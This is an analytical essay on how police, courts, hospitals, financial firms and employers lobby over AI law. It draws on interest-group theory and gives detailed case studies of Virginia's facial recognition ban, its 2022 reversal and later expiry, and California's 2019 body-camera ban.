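# How organized users of AI shape AI law: police, courts, hospitals, financial firms and employers

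## AI users as interest groups, and how influence can be tested

Laws on artificial intelligence bind both the companies that build AI systems and the organizations that use them. Most of the public argument is about the builders, but a law on face searches mainly binds police departments, and a law on automated hiring mainly binds employers. Police chiefs and sheriffs lobby through state associations, and hospitals, banks and employers lobby through trade associations. Between 2018 and 2026 such groups fought over AI rules in Virginia, California, Idaho, Colorado, New York City and the European Union, and over rules for health care and finance in many more places.

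The influence of organized users on AI law is hard to establish. When a group asks for a change and it appears in the next draft, the group claims the credit, but legislators might have made the change anyway. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly in older industries, and their results give some idea of what to expect from AI users.

### Deployers and developers

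AI statutes usually call the user a deployer and the builder a developer. Colorado's 2024 AI act defined a deployer as a person doing business in the state "that deploys a high-risk artificial intelligence system", and a developer as one that "develops or intentionally and substantially modifies" an AI system. A system was high-risk if it played a substantial part in a consequential decision, meaning one with a large effect on somebody's life, such as a decision on a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer a provider, and its definition of a deployer expressly includes public authorities, so it covers police forces. An organization can be both developer and deployer, as when a bank uses a credit model it wrote itself.

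A law has to choose between an AI system's developer and the organization using it because most duties must be assigned to someone. Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants, and the software ranks women lower. The developer picked the training data and can test the software on thousands of old applications. The employer chose which jobs to use it for and how low a ranking meant rejection, and only the employer knows who got hired. A law that requires bias tests or notices to applicants must say who is responsible for them, and a law that lets applicants sue must say whom they can sue. If the employer has to do the testing, it must vouch for software it cannot look inside, while a developer with the same duty may be held responsible for a cut-off that the employer set.

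AI developers and the organizations that deploy their models would each rather the other bore the legal duties. Kevin Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* One bad outcome raised in the interviews was regulation that shifts requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to deployers. The conflict is limited, though, because both sides usually prefer lighter duties and the largest business associations include both as members.

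Organized users tend to ask for the same few things. An exemption excludes a named group or use from a law. A deemed-compliance clause treats an organization as obeying the new law because it already obeys another one, which suits banks and hospitals that have had regulators for decades. Preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same subject, appeals to firms that operate in many states. Occasionally, organized users want tighter limits on AI because it threatens their work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists health care, financial services, education and lawyers among the entrenched groups with something to lose.

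### Face searches and risk scores

Two tools come up often in the disputes over police and courts. The first is facial recognition, software that turns a face in an image into a list of numbers and scores how similar that list is to those of stored faces. Pairs that score above a chosen threshold count as possible matches. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. In a live search, cameras scan everyone who walks past and check each face against a watchlist within seconds. In a retrospective search, an officer runs a saved image, such as a still from a shop's camera, through a database of mugshots or license photos. The software returns a ranked list of candidates, which a person has to check. False matches also increase with the size of the crowd. At a rate of one false match per 10,000 faces (an invented figure), cameras that scan 50,000 people outside a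 stadium would flag about five innocent people, however few wanted people were there. Lawmakers often treat the two kinds of search separately because a live search scans every passer-by.

A pretrial risk assessment is much simpler, often just a table of points. After an arrest, a judge has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The tool adds points for facts in the defendant's record, such as age, a pending charge, earlier convictions and missed court dates, and the total puts the defendant in a band. Its designers know from old cases what share of the people in each band missed court or were arrested again. A 20 percent risk means that about 20 of every 100 similar defendants in the past did so, and the score can't identify which ones. The judge can usually depart from the score. Critics object that arrest records reflect policing as well as crime, so people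 from heavily policed neighborhoods score worse for the same conduct. The deployer is a court or a county probation office, and the developer may be a company, a foundation or the court's own staff.

### Olson: why 40 firms beat two million people

The basic theory of who gets organized comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued, contrary to most earlier scholars, that people with a common interest won't necessarily band together to pursue it, even if every one of them is rational and would gain. A favorable law is a collective good, meaning that everybody in the group benefits from it whether or not they contributed to getting it. Each member of a large group does best by letting the others contribute. Since all of them can reason that way, nobody contributes unless the group can compel its members or offer them something that outsiders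 can't get.

Small groups can overcome the free-rider problem. Olson's condition is that one member's share of the group's gain exceeds C/V, where C is the cost of getting the good and V is its value to the whole group. That member would then gain more than the good costs, even when buying it alone.

In an invented example, a proposed AI rule would cost each of 40 firms $100,000 and be worth $5 to each of two million people. The firms would lose $4 million and the public would gain $10 million, for a net benefit of $6 million. A campaign certain to kill the rule would cost $60,000. One firm's share of the loss is 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and C/V is 60,000/4,000,000, or 1.5 percent, so the condition holds. A single firm could pay for the entire campaign and still be $40,000 better off than if the rule had passed. For a campaign to save the rule at the same price, C/V is only 0.6 percent, but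 each person's share of the gain is one two-millionth. Nobody would spend $60,000 to protect a $5 benefit, and most people wouldn't spend even an afternoon on it.

If the campaign costs $400,000 instead, no firm will pay for it alone. Forty contributions of $10,000 would cover it, though each firm would be somewhat tempted to let the others pay. But 40 firms are few enough to notice who didn't contribute, and a trade association can collect dues. The public would need 20 cents a person but has no way to collect the money.

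Olson thought that single industries had disproportionate power but that the business community as a whole did not, because it is a large group and, like other large groups, has trouble getting its members to contribute. He judged that the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers were no stronger than the big labor and farm organizations. This suggests that banks should find it easier to win a clause for banks in an AI law than employers in general find it to stop a general AI law.

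### Stigler: regulation that the industry wants

In 1971 the economist George Stigler extended the argument to government agencies in *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He listed four things they seek from the state: subsidies, limits on new competitors, power over rival or complementary products, and help keeping prices up. Scholars now call the general idea regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the article.

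Stigler's own study of truck weight limits was an early attempt to separate the influence of lobbying interests from other causes. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were then taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with trains. Stigler compared the limits across states. They were looser where farmers had more trucks, where railroad hauls were long (trucks competed poorly over distance), and where more of the highways had a good surface. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel ones. Stigler included highway quality to account for a cause unrelated to interest groups, since better roads can bear heavier trucks.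 The study shows that the limits matched the groups' interests, but it has no direct evidence of lobbying.

Stigler's thesis has always looked too sweeping. Even an essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. The thesis also fits AI users imperfectly, because they ask for exemptions from regulation more often than they ask for regulation. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mostly about rules that are too weak or missing, and only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors. The thesis fits best where a sector asks to answer only to its existing regulator.

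### Wilson: who pays and who gains

James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, thought capture theory much too simple. In *The Politics of Regulation*, a 1980 collection he edited, he argued that the kind of politics surrounding a policy depends on how the policy spreads its costs and benefits. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a long review of the book, sets out the four combinations. The AI examples below are not Wilson's.

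| Type of politics | Who bears the costs | Who gets the benefits | An example from AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The wide public | A few organizations | A clause that exempts banks from an AI law |
| Entrepreneurial | A few organizations | The wide public | A ban on face searches by police |
| Interest-group | A few organizations | A few others | A testing duty moved from developers to deployers |
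| Majoritarian | The wide public | The wide public | A tax-funded body that tests AI systems |

Organized users should do best in the client case, where outsiders have little reason to object. They should be most vulnerable in the entrepreneurial case, but only if someone rouses a public whose members each have little at stake. This "entrepreneur" might be a legislator, a journalist or a civil liberties group, and a scandal helps a great deal.

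DeLong repeats a question from the legal scholar Peter Schuck about how the scheme works when no one knows how a policy's costs and benefits will be distributed. This weakness matters for AI law, where such uncertainty is normal. Police would dispute the second row of the table and say that everyone bears the cost of a ban because more crimes go unsolved. Much of the lobbying in such a dispute aims to persuade legislators that the policy belongs in another row.

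### Culpepper: quiet politics

Culpepper (2010) points to a different variable, public attention, in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the closing chapter of his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*. He found that the more voters care about an issue, the less business managers can bend the rules that govern it. He studied company takeover law in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject with major consequences that almost no voters follow. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary on the blog Understanding Society, managers win in such quiet politics through their lobbying capacity and the deference that legislators and reporters show to their expertise. Campaign donations mattered less. In the book's abstract, Culpepper goes further and calls capacity and deference the true sources of managers' political influence.

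The theory leads to a prediction about AI users that can be checked against the record. A bank or employer federation should gain more from changing a definition on page 30 of a bill than from campaigning openly against the bill, and more in a slow month than in the weeks after a scandal. In a later article, Culpepper added that populist attacks on experts and elites can turn the usual strengths of business into weaknesses, because recognized expertise doesn't help with a public that distrusts experts.

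### Baumgartner: money and the status quo

All of these theories rely on chosen examples. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) set out to avoid this because they thought much research on lobbying relied on captivating cases that weren't typical. They drew organizations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more active organizations a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging in size from normal trade relations with China to the rate that Medicaid pays for social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, sorted 2,221 advocates into 214 "sides", each with a shared goal, and followed every issue for about four years.

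Baumgartner and colleagues report that 60 percent of the lobbying campaigns they studied failed to change policy. One of the best single predictors of success was whether a side was defending the existing policy. The research magazine UNC Endeavors reports that the team found no correlation between spending and which side won, a result that Baumgartner said shocked them all.

Money may still matter despite that result. Baumgartner's explanation, in Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, is that the wealthy won most of what they wanted long ago: "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it." Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile the finding with work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups do affect which policies pass. It argues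 that total spending on the two sides can cancel out while a small top tier of groups keeps getting its way. In the invented example above, the $60,000 campaign was certain to succeed. Without that certainty, the firms' advantage shrinks, though they remain the only side with a campaign. The sample is also limited to federal issues, nearly all with some link to Congress, while many of the AI disputes took place in state capitols and city halls, where a small group may find it easier to be heard.

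The advantage of the status quo first went to groups that wanted AI use left unrestricted, because there was usually no rule when lawmakers first took up these tools. Once a law passes, the advantage shifts to its supporters. Two common features of AI bills weaken that advantage. A delayed start date gives opponents a year or two to seek changes before anyone has to comply. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A group that can't stop a restriction has good reason to ask for one or the other.

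### Police and courts as lobbies

Police departments and courts are part of the government, while most of this theory is about firms pressing on the government from outside. Wilson did not see this as a problem. In a passage quoted in *Quotation of the Day* (2013) on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, he reasoned that if airlines try to capture the agency that regulates them, professors will try to capture the National Science Foundation, and teachers the Department of Education. The Washington study supports him. About 40 percent of the advocates that Baumgartner and colleagues counted were government officials, and many lobbied other officials.

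The difference affects both organization and testimony. A police department already has a chain of command and salaried staff who can spend a working day at the capitol, so it hardly faces the free-rider problem that Olson described. When a committee considers a bill on face searches, it calls a police chief as an expert on policing, but the chief also has a stake in the result. Often only the department knows how many searches it ran and how many helped an investigation. Judges and court administrators have similar standing on bail bills, and their views carry added weight because they will have to apply whatever passes.

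Money matters less for police departments and courts, which don't finance campaigns as firms do. Police unions are the exception, because they do finance campaigns and candidates value their endorsements. Sheriffs are elected in most states and run their own campaigns. If Culpepper is right that deference counts for more than donations, the lack of campaign money does police chiefs little harm. His rule about public attention applies less well to the police. Attention tends to hurt banks, but it can hurt the police after a wrongful arrest and help them during a rise in crime, so the effect of a loud debate is hard to predict.

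### Counting the lobbyists

The best count of people lobbying on AI in Washington comes from *Generative Influence*, a report by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the advocacy group Public Citizen. They searched the disclosure forms that lobbyists filed with the House of Representatives from 2020 through 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers. The number of people who lobbied on these subjects at least once rose from 1,332 in 2022, or 11 percent of federal lobbyists, to 3,570 in 2025, or 26 percent of 13,699. Because one lobbyist may serve several clients, they also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Those pairs rose from 1,672 to 6,110 over the same three years, and companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 2025 pairs.

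Software and services firms supplied only about 30 percent of the lobbyists working for corporate clients. Media came next with 9 percent, then financial services with 8 percent, and health care equipment and services ranked fourth. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists of any client, with 91, ahead of Microsoft with 63. The Retail Industry Leaders Association had 31, and the American Hospital Association and Walmart had 28 each. Most of these clients are users of AI, or groups with many users among their members.

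The industry labels are only a rough guide to which clients are deployers. The largest client under financial services was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, while banks have their own heading far down the chart. Meta and Google are listed under media. A lobbyist also counts in full even if AI was one item among twenty, and Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that a search for set phrases misses filings that describe the same business in other words. A count can't support their claim that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, since the forms don't even record which side a lobbyist took. Police hardly appear in these numbers because federal law exempts public officials acting in their official capacity from registering as lobbyists. A police chief who flies to Washington to argue for face searches is therefore not counted.

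### Testing a claim of influence

Numbers like these show who took part, but not whether taking part changed anything. It is hard to show that a group's lobbying, and not something else, caused an outcome the group wanted. This is called the attribution problem.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on public comments, the written submissions that anyone can send to a US agency about a proposed rule. It cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argues that a match between a rule and a group's wishes does not by itself prove capture. It also cites a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cite comments in order to reject them, which helps to protect the rule in court. Other studies in the review find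 that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, do have disproportionate influence on final rules. Tran and colleagues also analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI dockets. At equal length, business comments contained less evidence than those of other commenters, and universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. This weakens the idea that business gets its way by swamping regulators with technical material, but Tran and colleagues did not trace whether the comments altered any rule.

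Capture also requires more than influence. Wei and colleagues define it as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. Whether a policy goes against the public interest is hard to settle, as their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. The experts most often pointed to agenda-setting (15 of 17) and direct advocacy (13) as the ways industry exerts influence, yet most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. These are informed impressions from early 2024, given by people with no current ties to the companies that develop such models, and counting them doesn't measure how much industry changed policy. The study also covers only companies. For police, courts and hospitals, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether the group changed the text, and to let readers judge whether the change was bad.

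Testing whether a group influenced a law requires a demand on the record, such as a letter, testimony or a published position, dated before the change. The bill's text must then have changed in a matching way, and comparing two versions shows whether it did. Checking rival explanations takes the most work. Other groups or the governor may have asked for the same thing. A court ruling, a budget estimate or a notorious crime may have moved votes, or the sponsor may have planned the concession from the start.

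In a hypothetical case, a hospital association asks a committee in March to exempt software already covered by federal health-privacy rules from an AI bill, and the April version includes the exemption. The timing suggests that the association influenced the bill, but this evidence is weaker if the governor's office made the same request in February and a neighboring state's law has the same clause. The association may still have mattered, and may even have talked to the governor first, but the record shows only that it wanted the clause and got it. The evidence of influence would be stronger if the new wording copied the association's letter or the sponsor had publicly explained the change, and stronger still if a second organized group had opposed the exemption.

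The test can miss influence that leaves no written record, such as a private meeting or a legislator's decision to drop an idea because she expects sheriffs to object. It can also overstate the influence of groups that only want to block things. Most campaigns for change fail, so a group that opposes every AI bill will see most of them die even if it does nothing. A failed bill is therefore weak evidence of influence unless somebody can show that it was on course to pass. A late exemption in a bill that passed is much better evidence. Baumgartner and colleagues raised a further objection to this whole kind of study, which is that disputes that attract attention are not a random sample. A handful of them can show how organized users get their way, but not how often.

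## Virginia: police groups and the facial recognition ban, 2021–2025

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly allowed it. The legislature allowed it in 2022, as police chiefs and sheriffs were urging. In 2025 the state asked departments how they had used the technology, which makes it possible to compare what police groups lobbied for with what their members later did.

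### How the ban passed

The ban began with an investigation by The Virginian-Pilot newspaper, which found that gang detectives in Norfolk had been using a Clearview AI app to identify suspects without city leaders' knowledge. Clearview had copied billions of face images from social media and other websites. Delegate Lashrecse Aird, a Democrat, responded with House Bill 2031, which would have banned facial recognition in any locality whose leaders had not passed an ordinance permitting it.

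In the Senate, Republican Ryan McDougle made the bill much stricter with an amendment that let only the state legislature give permission. He worried about a "hodgepodge" of local laws, according to an Associated Press story carried by iNFOnews. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* preserves the wording for campus police. A department could not buy or deploy the technology without a statute that mentioned it by name, and any such statute had to keep the system under the department's "exclusive control". Aird called this a "de facto ban" because most agencies relied on Clearview AI's database, according to Burke Connection's *Privacy Advocates Urge Veto*.

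No legislator voted against the bill, and the police raised little or no objection while it was pending. In *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), the Security Industry Association, a trade group for security companies, attributes this to haste during the peak of the pandemic. A simpler reason is that the sheriffs did not know the text had changed. John Jones, executive director of the Virginia Sheriffs' Association, told the Associated Press that he thought the legislature had approved Aird's original version, with its local option.

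Jones objected only after the bill passed, saying that it went "way too far" and had no exclusions. His association asked Governor Ralph Northam for a reenactment clause, which would have required a second vote the following year before the ban could become law. Northam did not add one but proposed an exemption for airport police, which the House accepted by 99 to 1 and the Senate unanimously, as Government Technology reported. The ban took effect on July 1, 2021, and did not apply to the State Police. In Culpepper's account of quiet politics, low public attention usually favors organized groups, but it did not help the sheriffs because they weren't following the bill either.

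Some departments lost a tool they had used heavily. State Senator Scott Surovell, a Democrat from Fairfax County, said the county's police had run more than 12,000 searches before the ban. The ban also barred Virginia's local police from using a system with about 1.4 million mugshots, shared by fourteen local and federal agencies around Washington.

### SB 741 and the governor's meeting

In January 2022 Surovell introduced Senate Bill 741 to replace the ban with rules. Delegate Jay Leftwich, a Republican from Chesapeake, sponsored a companion bill. The two chambers passed different versions of Leftwich's bill and never reconciled them, as Plural Policy's *HB 1339* (2022) records, so the Senate bill went forward. By then Aird had left the House.

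At a committee hearing on February 9, Christian Quinn, a retired police major, testified that police had used facial recognition in thousands of cases with no misidentifications. He also described a case in which his side told detectives they had the wrong suspect, because the man had been in custody at the time. The Security Industry Association quotes this testimony with approval, but it is hard to check because only the police held the records.

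Opponents came from both parties. WVTF's *The debate over police use of facial recognition technology isn't over* (2022) listed Republican House Speaker Todd Gilbert and Black Caucus chairman Lamont Bagby against the bill. The previous Speaker, Democrat Eileen Filler-Corn, and the Republican majority leader supported it. In the House debate, Democrat Cia Price spoke about over-policing of minority neighborhoods, and Republican Nick Freitas spoke about big government, according to WRVA's *Facial Recognition Bill Killed, Then Reconsidered*.

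The votes were close in the House and comfortable in the Senate. These are the main ones in LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022), a bill-tracking site's record:

| Date in 2022 | Chamber | Step | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 15 | Senate | Passes the bill | 26 | 14 |
| March 3 | House | Defeats the bill, then agrees to reconsider it | 46 | 53 |
| March 9 | House | Passes it with Leftwich's amendments | 54 | 42 |
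| March 10 | Senate | Accepts the House version | 27 | 13 |
| April 27 | Senate | Accepts the governor's amendments | 28 | 12 |
| April 27 | House | Rejects the governor's amendments on a tie | 49 | 49 |
| April 27 | House | Accepts them on a second vote | 50 | 46 |

Supporters added two restrictions to the bill to win over doubters. One banned tracking a known person in real time, and the other put the State Police under the same rules as local departments. Leftwich used the second to argue for the bill, telling members that the State Police already had the technology, so the choice was whether they would use it "with guardrails or not".

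The ACLU of Virginia and five other groups, including the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, wrote to all legislators against the bill. Their letter, *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State*, cited the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false match. The groups objected that police could search without a warrant and that the departments would audit themselves. Surovell answered that no court could handle 12,000 warrant requests, and that police don't need a warrant for lineups, which he said have a 40 percent error rate.

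The bill then went to the new governor, Glenn Youngkin, a Republican. On March 30 he held a meeting that the Virginia Association of Chiefs of Police described in a post titled *Va. Law Enforcement Leaders Meet with Gov. Youngkin About Facial Recognition Technology*. The association sent five chiefs. The State Police, two sheriffs' groups, the Indigent Defense Commission, the US Chamber of Commerce, the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, and Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology also took part. The post does not record who argued what, but the association clearly supported the bill, since it called the technology a "limited, investigative tool" and thanked Surovell and Leftwich for developing the legislation. Georgetown's center had published critical research on police face searches for years, which suggests that Youngkin heard objections as well.

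Two letters put more pressure on Youngkin. The Chamber of Commerce's *SB 741 Support Letter* (Crenshaw, 2022), dated April 5, urged him to sign the bill and praised its accuracy test for software and state approval of vendors. In a letter that the Virginia Sheriffs' Association posted as *Bedford County Sheriff's Office*, the county's sheriff argued that the bill would bring missing children home and put predators in prison.

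Youngkin asked for small changes. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, they required the State Police's model policy to cover training and explain how the State Police would handle requests for help from local departments. The ACLU of Virginia said the amendments did not address its concerns. The chiefs had promised the governor more data and examples of policies, so they may have suggested these additions, but the State Police or a critic who wanted better-trained officers could equally have done so.

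### What the police gained and what they accepted

The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2022), allowed 14 uses. Police could search for a suspect on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the probable cause needed for a warrant. They could also try to identify crime victims, missing people, witnesses, the dead, people in custody, human traffickers and people using false identity documents. Other permitted uses included vetting undercover officers and responding to an imminent threat. Several of the 14 uses cover people not suspected of any crime. The act also dropped the 2021 requirement of exclusive control, which had ruled out outside databases such as Clearview AI's.

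In return, the police accepted these conditions:

- **Accuracy.** The software had to find the right person at least 98 percent of the time on one or more relevant datasets in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, with "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. The state's purchasing division had to approve each product.
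- **Model policy.** The State Police had to publish one by January 1, 2023, with rules on training and a second examiner to confirm each initial finding. Local departments had to adopt it or write one at least as strict.
- **Warrants.** Police could not use a match in an affidavit for a search or arrest warrant. A defendant could still use a match as evidence of innocence.
- **Surveillance.** The act banned tracking an identified person in public in real time, and also building a face database from live video.
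- **Reporting.** By April 1 each year, chiefs had to publish the number of searches, the crimes involved, the demographics of the people searched for and the number of cases closed.
- **Penalties.** Misuse was a misdemeanor, and a second violation cost the operator the job.
- **Sunset.** The whole act would expire on July 1, 2026.

The act's accuracy floor was weaker than it sounds, because a true-positive rate of 98 percent measures only how often the software finds someone who is in the database. The act set no limit on how often the software could flag an innocent person when the person sought was not in the database. The ACLU of Virginia also argued that NIST tested the software on databases much smaller than those the police search. The Security Industry Association answered that the tests used up to 12 million images, at least as many as police would have. That is true of mugshot collections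 but not of Clearview AI, whose database held more than three billion images.

The warrant rule was a real concession, because a detective with a match still had to find other evidence before asking a judge for a warrant. But it did not meet the opponents' main demand, that a judge approve the facial recognition search itself.

### Other explanations for the reversal

Police groups got the ban lifted, as they wanted, but several other things could have produced the same result. Several lawmakers told the Associated Press in 2022, in a story carried by Insurance Journal, that they had always seen the ban as a temporary measure to give the legislature time to study the technology. The 2021 text partly supports this, since it anticipated a later authorizing statute. But the ban had no end date, unlike California's moratorium on facial recognition in body cameras, and Northam had not taken up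 the sheriffs' request for a second vote. McDougle, who wrote the strict version, opposed SB 741 as "not as restrictive as it should be". The claim that the ban was meant to be temporary looks partly like an explanation legislators gave afterward for changing their minds.

Another possible explanation is that Republicans won the governorship and the House between the two votes, but the change of majority seems to have mattered little, except that it came with the departure of Aird, the ban's best-known defender. The Senate, still under Democratic control, supported the bill more strongly than the House did. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022) shows that 17 Democratic senators and only nine Republicans voted for it in February. When the House passed it in March, 31 of 52 Republicans and 23 of 48 Democrats voted yes. If members of each party had voted at those rates in the previous House, which had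 55 Democrats and 45 Republicans, the bill would have received about 53 votes, one fewer than it did.

Vendors had the most direct commercial interest. The state approval process would steer sales to companies whose products score well in federal tests, and the Chamber of Commerce praised that clause. Its letter is dated almost four weeks after the legislature settled the text, so it can't have shaped the wording, though it may have encouraged Youngkin to sign. The Security Industry Association's article appeared around the same time and shows that vendors were satisfied but not what they had asked for in January. Vendors and police wanted the same thing in 2022, and the public record doesn't show how much each influenced the law.

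According to the Security Industry Association, the case of a serial killer whom the press called the "shopping cart killer" and a murder at a cash machine in Falls Church also featured prominently in the debate. Both cases were in Northern Virginia, Surovell's part of the state, so he had his own reasons to act, whether or not the chiefs asked him to. His county's police had run 12,000 searches, and he would have known without hearing it from a lobbyist that they missed the tool.

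The record supports a moderate claim of police influence. The sheriffs objected in 2021, before any bill to lift the ban, and police supplied the testimony and sent five chiefs to the governor's meeting. The House passed the bill by 54 votes to 42, so it would have failed on a tie if six members had switched sides. With a margin that small, any of several supporters could have been decisive, so nobody can show that the police were.

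### No reported use

The act ordered a review of how police had used the technology. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) appeared that November. The agency checked the data departments submitted and searched their websites and social media pages. No local or campus department reported a search for 2023 or 2024. The State Police reported none for 2022 through 2024, although they had the software until they stopped using it in March 2024.

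The agency then surveyed 199 local and campus departments to find out why. It received 164 replies and analyzed 154 after discarding ten duplicate or faulty ones. Of these, 151 departments said they had not used facial recognition in 2023 or 2024, either directly or through another agency or a commercial vendor. Of the three that said they had, two had withheld their data to protect ongoing investigations, as the act allowed, and the third did not know about the reporting duty.

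Of the 151 departments, 132 had not considered the technology. The agency asked those 132 why, and each could give more than one reason.

| Reason for not considering facial recognition | Departments (of 132) |
|---|---|
| No money | 67 |
| Never thought of it | 57 |
| Not enough staff | 37 |
| Not useful for their kind of cases | 22 |
| Other reasons | 11 |
| Difficulty meeting the reporting guide | 5 |
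| Difficulty meeting the model policy | 3 |

The other 19 departments had considered the software and rejected it, 13 of them for lack of money. Only one of the 19 blamed the model policy. The act's conditions may have mattered more than these answers suggest, since training, a second examiner and annual reports all take staff and money. Departments that never considered the software also had no reason to find out what the rules would cost. One chief wrote, "I will not expend tax dollars on unknown moves by the legislature." Another department said it could get access through partner agencies if needed. When the agency asked the 132 about the next two years, 26 said they might consider the technology.

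These figures depend on departments being honest and knowing what their own officers do, and Virginia's history gives reasons to doubt both. The Burke Connection reported that police in Hampton and Newport News first denied using Clearview AI and later admitted it. Norfolk's detectives had used it without the city's leaders knowing, and State Police supervisors took about five months to discover that troopers had opened trial accounts. In addition, 35 departments never replied to the survey, and the agency gave no separate figures for sheriffs' offices, though sheriffs had lobbied for the bill. The survey covered departments that had published nothing, and three admitted use, which suggests that the true number is above three. For use to be widespread, however, concealment would have to be far more common than these cases show.

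### A power that few departments used

Most departments in Virginia are small, and a tool that Fairfax County used 12,000 times may be of no use to a town where, as one respondent put it, nearly everyone travels by car. Police groups may have fought for the act anyway because an association can lobby for what its largest members want while the rest go along. That explains the survey better than the reports, because if the largest departments wanted the tool, Fairfax and the other earlier users should have reported searches, and none did. Before their first search under the act, they needed a state-approved product, a published policy and trained operators, so they could not simply go back to their old systems.

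The results also weaken the promises that supporters made in 2022. If police urgently needed the technology to find missing children and killers, two years of legal access should have produced some examples. The reports contain none, and the two departments that withheld their data may hold the only evidence. The results don't show that face searches fail to solve crimes, but they suggest that the ban had hindered most departments less than their associations implied. They also mean that the wrongful arrests the ACLU feared had little chance to happen under the act.

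The legislature had set up a four-year trial, with a report due in November 2025 so that members could use it before the July 2026 expiry. With no data to analyze, the Department of Criminal Justice Services declined to make recommendations. The whole act then expired, not just its reporting duty. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for police and prosecutors, listed the whole act as expiring and included no new law to renew it. In the state code as of July 17, 2026, the 2021 ban is again in effect for campus police, and the same expiry clause covers the section on local police. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* marked the State Police rules as effective only until July 1, and those rules had no earlier version to return to. The expiry therefore restored the ban for local departments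 and removed the 2022 limits from the State Police, the one force that the original ban had not covered.

If the chiefs' association asked for a renewal, it did not get one. It may have had little reason to ask, since few of its members would have noticed the difference. A group may fight a restriction that barely affects it, and police may have been defending their broader freedom to choose investigative tools without first asking the legislature. This is a guess, but the survey gives it slight support. One department cited public resistance to license-plate readers, cameras that log passing cars, as a reason to stay away from facial recognition. Potomac Local News' *Virginia lawmakers push statewide ban on license plate readers* (2026) reported in December 2026 that Aird, now a state senator, plans a bill for 2027 to ban the readers statewide. Surovell prefers tighter rules to a ban.

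## California: police groups, facial recognition and license-plate readers, 2019–2026

Police groups in Virginia accepted a long list of conditions to get a ban lifted. Police groups in California faced proposals ranging from an outright ban to a rule that hardly changed the law. Staff of the state's legislative committees write an analysis of each bill that lists the organizations for and against it, and these lists show fairly precisely which limits police groups would accept.

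### The body-camera ban of 2019

Assemblymember Phil Ting, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Assembly Bill 1215 in February 2019. Police forces had adopted body cameras partly to hold officers to account, and Ting argued that facial recognition would turn the cameras into a tool for watching the public. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019), barred police from using any biometric surveillance system "in connection with an officer camera" or its footage. A department could not ask another agency to run the search for it, but it could use software to blur faces before releasing a recording. Anyone could seek a court order against a department that broke the rule, though the act itself did not provide for damages. The ban did not cover images from other sources, such as the security-camera stills that Los Angeles police had been comparing with mugshots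 since 2009.

The main police associations opposed the bill, including the California Police Chiefs Association, the California State Sheriffs' Association, the California Peace Officers Association and two county groups of sheriffs' officers (Symon 2019, *RECAP*). At a June Senate hearing reported by Courthouse News, Cory Salzillo of the sheriffs' association argued that facial recognition could help departments redact footage and identify suspects. Darryl Lucien, speaking for the Los Angeles Police Protective League, the city's police union, asked Ting to hold off on a blanket ban and consider amendments that would give the technology time to improve.

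Police were mostly defending the option to use facial recognition in the future. The Tenth Amendment Center (2019), a group that campaigns against federal power and supported the ban, cited a USA Today report that no California agency was using facial recognition with body cameras. But the ban also covered other cameras that officers carried, and there it had an immediate effect. The Tenth Amendment Center later reported that a face-search system shared by more than 30 agencies around San Diego shut down the day the law took effect, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, demanded it.

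The Assembly, the lower house, passed the bill in May 2019 by 45 votes to 17, with no expiry date. The Senate amended it on August 27 to end the ban on January 1, 2027, and on September 6 moved that date up to January 1, 2023. The bill needed 21 votes in the Senate, which passed it on September 11 by 22 to 15, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1215* (2019). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October.

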